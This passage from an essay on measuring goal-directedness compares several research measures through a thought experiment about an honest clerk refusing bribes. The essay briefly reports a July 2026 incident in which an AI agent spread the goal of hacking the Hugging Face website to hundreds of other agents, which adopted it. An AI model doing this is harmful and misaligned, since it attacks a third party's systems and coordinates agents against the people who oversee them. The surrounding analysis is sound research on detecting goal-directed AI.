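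The table gives the average score per statement for three goals the clerk might have. In the first column, every statement is false and signing pays 1,000. In the other columns, half the statements are true, and signing pays 1,000 or 6,000 equally often, whether or not the statement is true.

| Candidate goal | Honest clerk, all statements false | Honest clerk, half true | Clerk who refuses only bribes below 5,000, half true |
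|---|---|---|---|
| More money | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Less money | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Not having signed a falsehood | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0 |

If the clerk sees only false statements, the observer can't tell whether she wants to be rich, poor or honest. Adding the minus sign would change the first score to −0.69, but wanting to be poor and wanting to be honest would still score the same. True statements with a fee attached break the tie, because she signs those and takes the money.

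Her score for honesty is then only 0.35 because a wish not to have signed falsehoods doesn't explain why she signs the true statements. A goal that combines money with a penalty for each false signature explains both, and scores 0.69. Any penalty above 6,000 gives the same score, so the measure can't show how absolute her honesty is. The third clerk scores 0.69 for the same kind of goal with a penalty of 5,000. She scores zero for honesty alone because she signs half of the false statements, as someone tossing a coin would, so the zero doesn't show that honesty has no influence on her.

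The score also depends on how often honesty makes a difference. In an office where one statement in a hundred is false, the honest clerk scores only 0.007 per statement for not signing a falsehood. MacDermott and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small grid world. As they enlarged the goal area, the best policy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have reached it anyway.

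### What the score leaves out

Any deterministic policy can get the maximum score if goals may refer to the system's own acts. MacDermott and colleagues consider this trivial, for the same reason that the construction over whole histories is trivial. They therefore let the observer choose target variables that exclude the acts, such as the state of the world afterwards. If money is the only target variable, the honest clerk in the middle column scores zero for every goal, and she seems to have no goal because the observer has excluded what she cares about. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may mean only that the observer did not measure the right variable.

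A high score can also mislead. Suppose the observer adds the contents of the file as a second target, and the colleague is always at his desk. The honest clerk then scores 0.69 for the goal of having more money when the statement in the file is true and less when it is false. That goal predicts her choices perfectly and is defined without reference to her acts, but it isn't what she cares about.

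They also prove a theorem about "pseudo-terminal goals": if a decision affects a distant result only through certain intermediate events, the decision-maker scores at least as high for the intermediate events as for the distant result. Suppose a clerk refuses to sign false pages because she fears prison, and her signature could send her there only by appearing on the page. She then scores at least as high for keeping her name off false pages as for staying out of prison, so a high score for honesty is equally good evidence of fear. This is probably the measure's most serious limitation for the dispute between Weber and Mises, which depends on distinguishing a person who refuses out of duty from one who refuses out of prudence.

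The obvious way to tell the two apart is to change the circumstances, for instance by dismissing the auditors. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the circumstances in which the observer watched the system, and they suggest combining it with experimental changes like those Kenton and colleagues use. But they object that Kenton and colleagues get different answers for the same mouse depending on whether the modeller labels certain variables as "mechanisms".

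A test of intention by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues helps break some of the ties. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, under this test, an agent brought about an outcome intentionally if it would have found another policy just as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. The clerk would still prefer to refuse if she were certain not to get the 1,000 either way, so she didn't refuse in order to be poorer. She also can't have intended to keep the statement out of the file, because an agent can't intentionally cause what it can't influence.

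The test can't be applied to the refusal itself, because nobody can guarantee that she has not signed and still leave her free to sign, but it can be applied to vouching. If the office declares that signatures vouch for nothing, she vouches for no falsehood whether or not she signs. If she then signs for 1,000, she had intended not to vouch.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes a measure that doesn't require the observer to name a goal. It is the ratio between the probability of getting a policy by optimising for a randomly chosen reward and the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In another version, only a few states or transitions carry a reward, so the best policy has to look far ahead. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to estimate these ratios in 10,000 small artificial environments. The most useful feature was whether a policy made moves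 that left the state unchanged. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed made fewer of these moves.

The honest clerk would score poorly on these classifiers, because refusing changes neither her nor the file, and her honesty applies to every page rather than to a few rewarded ones. A clerk who would falsify anything to get one promotion is much closer to what the classifiers learned to detect. That criterion may be sensible for finding ambitious AI systems, which was the purpose of the research, but it is narrower than having a goal.

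### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of several arguments based on the mouse and its cheese, they replace the cheese with a black hole, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. Every route is then equally good, so an observer can't distinguish a mouse that wants the black hole from one that wanders at random. The clerk's situation is similar, since the file will contain the false statement whatever she does.

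This argument has little force against MacDermott and colleagues, because their score is zero whenever every policy achieves the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a zero shows only that every way of behaving fits the goal equally well, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe their score as evidence.

The argument from detail is better. We can ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and whether it wants it now or would settle for cheese it could eat later. Similarly, the clerk's refusals fit the goal of not signing falsehoods, but they also fit the narrower goals of not signing them at work or not signing ones that could mislead someone. An observer can test the last of these by offering her a falsehood that nobody will read, but he can always think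 of a narrower goal that fits everything she has done so far. Still, any generalisation from a limited record has this problem, including one about how stones fall, so it isn't a special reason to doubt that there are facts about goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether one can identify a system's goals by examining its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks to do one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because very different weights can serve the same goal, though they allow that their classifiers may have been unsuited to the problem. Xu and Rivera had some success in 2024 with the language model LLaMA-2-7B, but they were trying to detect whether its training had rewarded a few words or all of them, rather than what goal the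 model had.

They conclude that a measurement describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts this premise but replies that the existing measures specify which candidate goals they use, so the interpretation is explicit. A good score shows that the behaviour is close to what maximising *some* function would produce, but not that the function belongs to the agent.

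The clerk's scores support this reply. Any two observers who agree on the statements, the fees and the candidate goals will calculate that she scores zero for money and 0.35 for not having signed a falsehood. They can get the arithmetic wrong, so the scores are hardly a matter of taste. But an observer who concludes from these scores that avoiding false signatures is her own end is adding a claim that the calculation doesn't establish.

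### Willingness, and looking inside

Some more recent research on language models separates a system's goals from its abilities. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, a 2025 method by Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimates a model's abilities in controlled tasks. It then works out the best performance those abilities would allow on a larger task and checks how fully the model uses them.

This method distinguishes the clerk's honesty from incompetence. She signs her name and collects a fee whenever a statement is true, so her failure to collect the bribe shows that she is unwilling rather than unable. An incompetent clerk would do equally badly on true statements. But the method measures only willingness to do a task that the experimenter sets, so it would give the honest clerk a low score for earning money without showing what she was doing instead.

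*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of the model's internal representations. The behavioural tests alter the environment and set several goals at once, to see whether the apparent goal persists. An observer applying the same approach to the clerk would have to examine her reasoning as well as her choices. Weber always allowed such evidence, while Mises treated anything people say about their wants as only a comment on what they do.

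No agreed definition had emerged by September 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, offers only "a start" towards one. It describes the intentional stance as increasingly useful for AI agents, and cites an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. It sets out two views of what a goal is. On one, an agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, and on the other, it is an active predictor whose goal is a probability distribution. The first view's utility function applies to whole trajectories, so without further restrictions it could again describe anything.

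### The verdicts compared

The next table applies the three main definitions to the clerk who would never sign a falsehood, the clerk who refuses only bribes below 5,000, and a thermostat that switches a heater on and off. The clerks are again offered fees of 1,000 and 6,000 to sign true and false statements, and the colleague is always at work.

| Definition | Would never sign a falsehood | Refuses only bribes below 5,000 | Thermostat |
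|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent if honesty is among a few candidate goals | Agent if money minus a penalty is among them | Borderline |
| Kenton and colleagues, if vouching is not an effect of signing | Not an agent | Agent | Not an agent, except together with its designers |
| Kenton and colleagues, if vouching is an effect of signing | Agent | Agent | Not an agent, except together with its designers |
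| MacDermott and colleagues, goals about money or temperature alone | 0 for money | 0.31 for money | 0.69 for room temperature |
| MacDermott and colleagues, goals that may include acts | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The clerk with a price counts as goal-directed in every row if the observer considers the right goal. The strictest clerk's classification changes whenever the definition allows her to value the act itself or what it amounts to.

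The thermostat's high scores are less impressive than they look, because the unsigned score treats the worst policy like the best. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, which is now the worst thing it could do. It still gets 0.69 for the goal of keeping the room warm.
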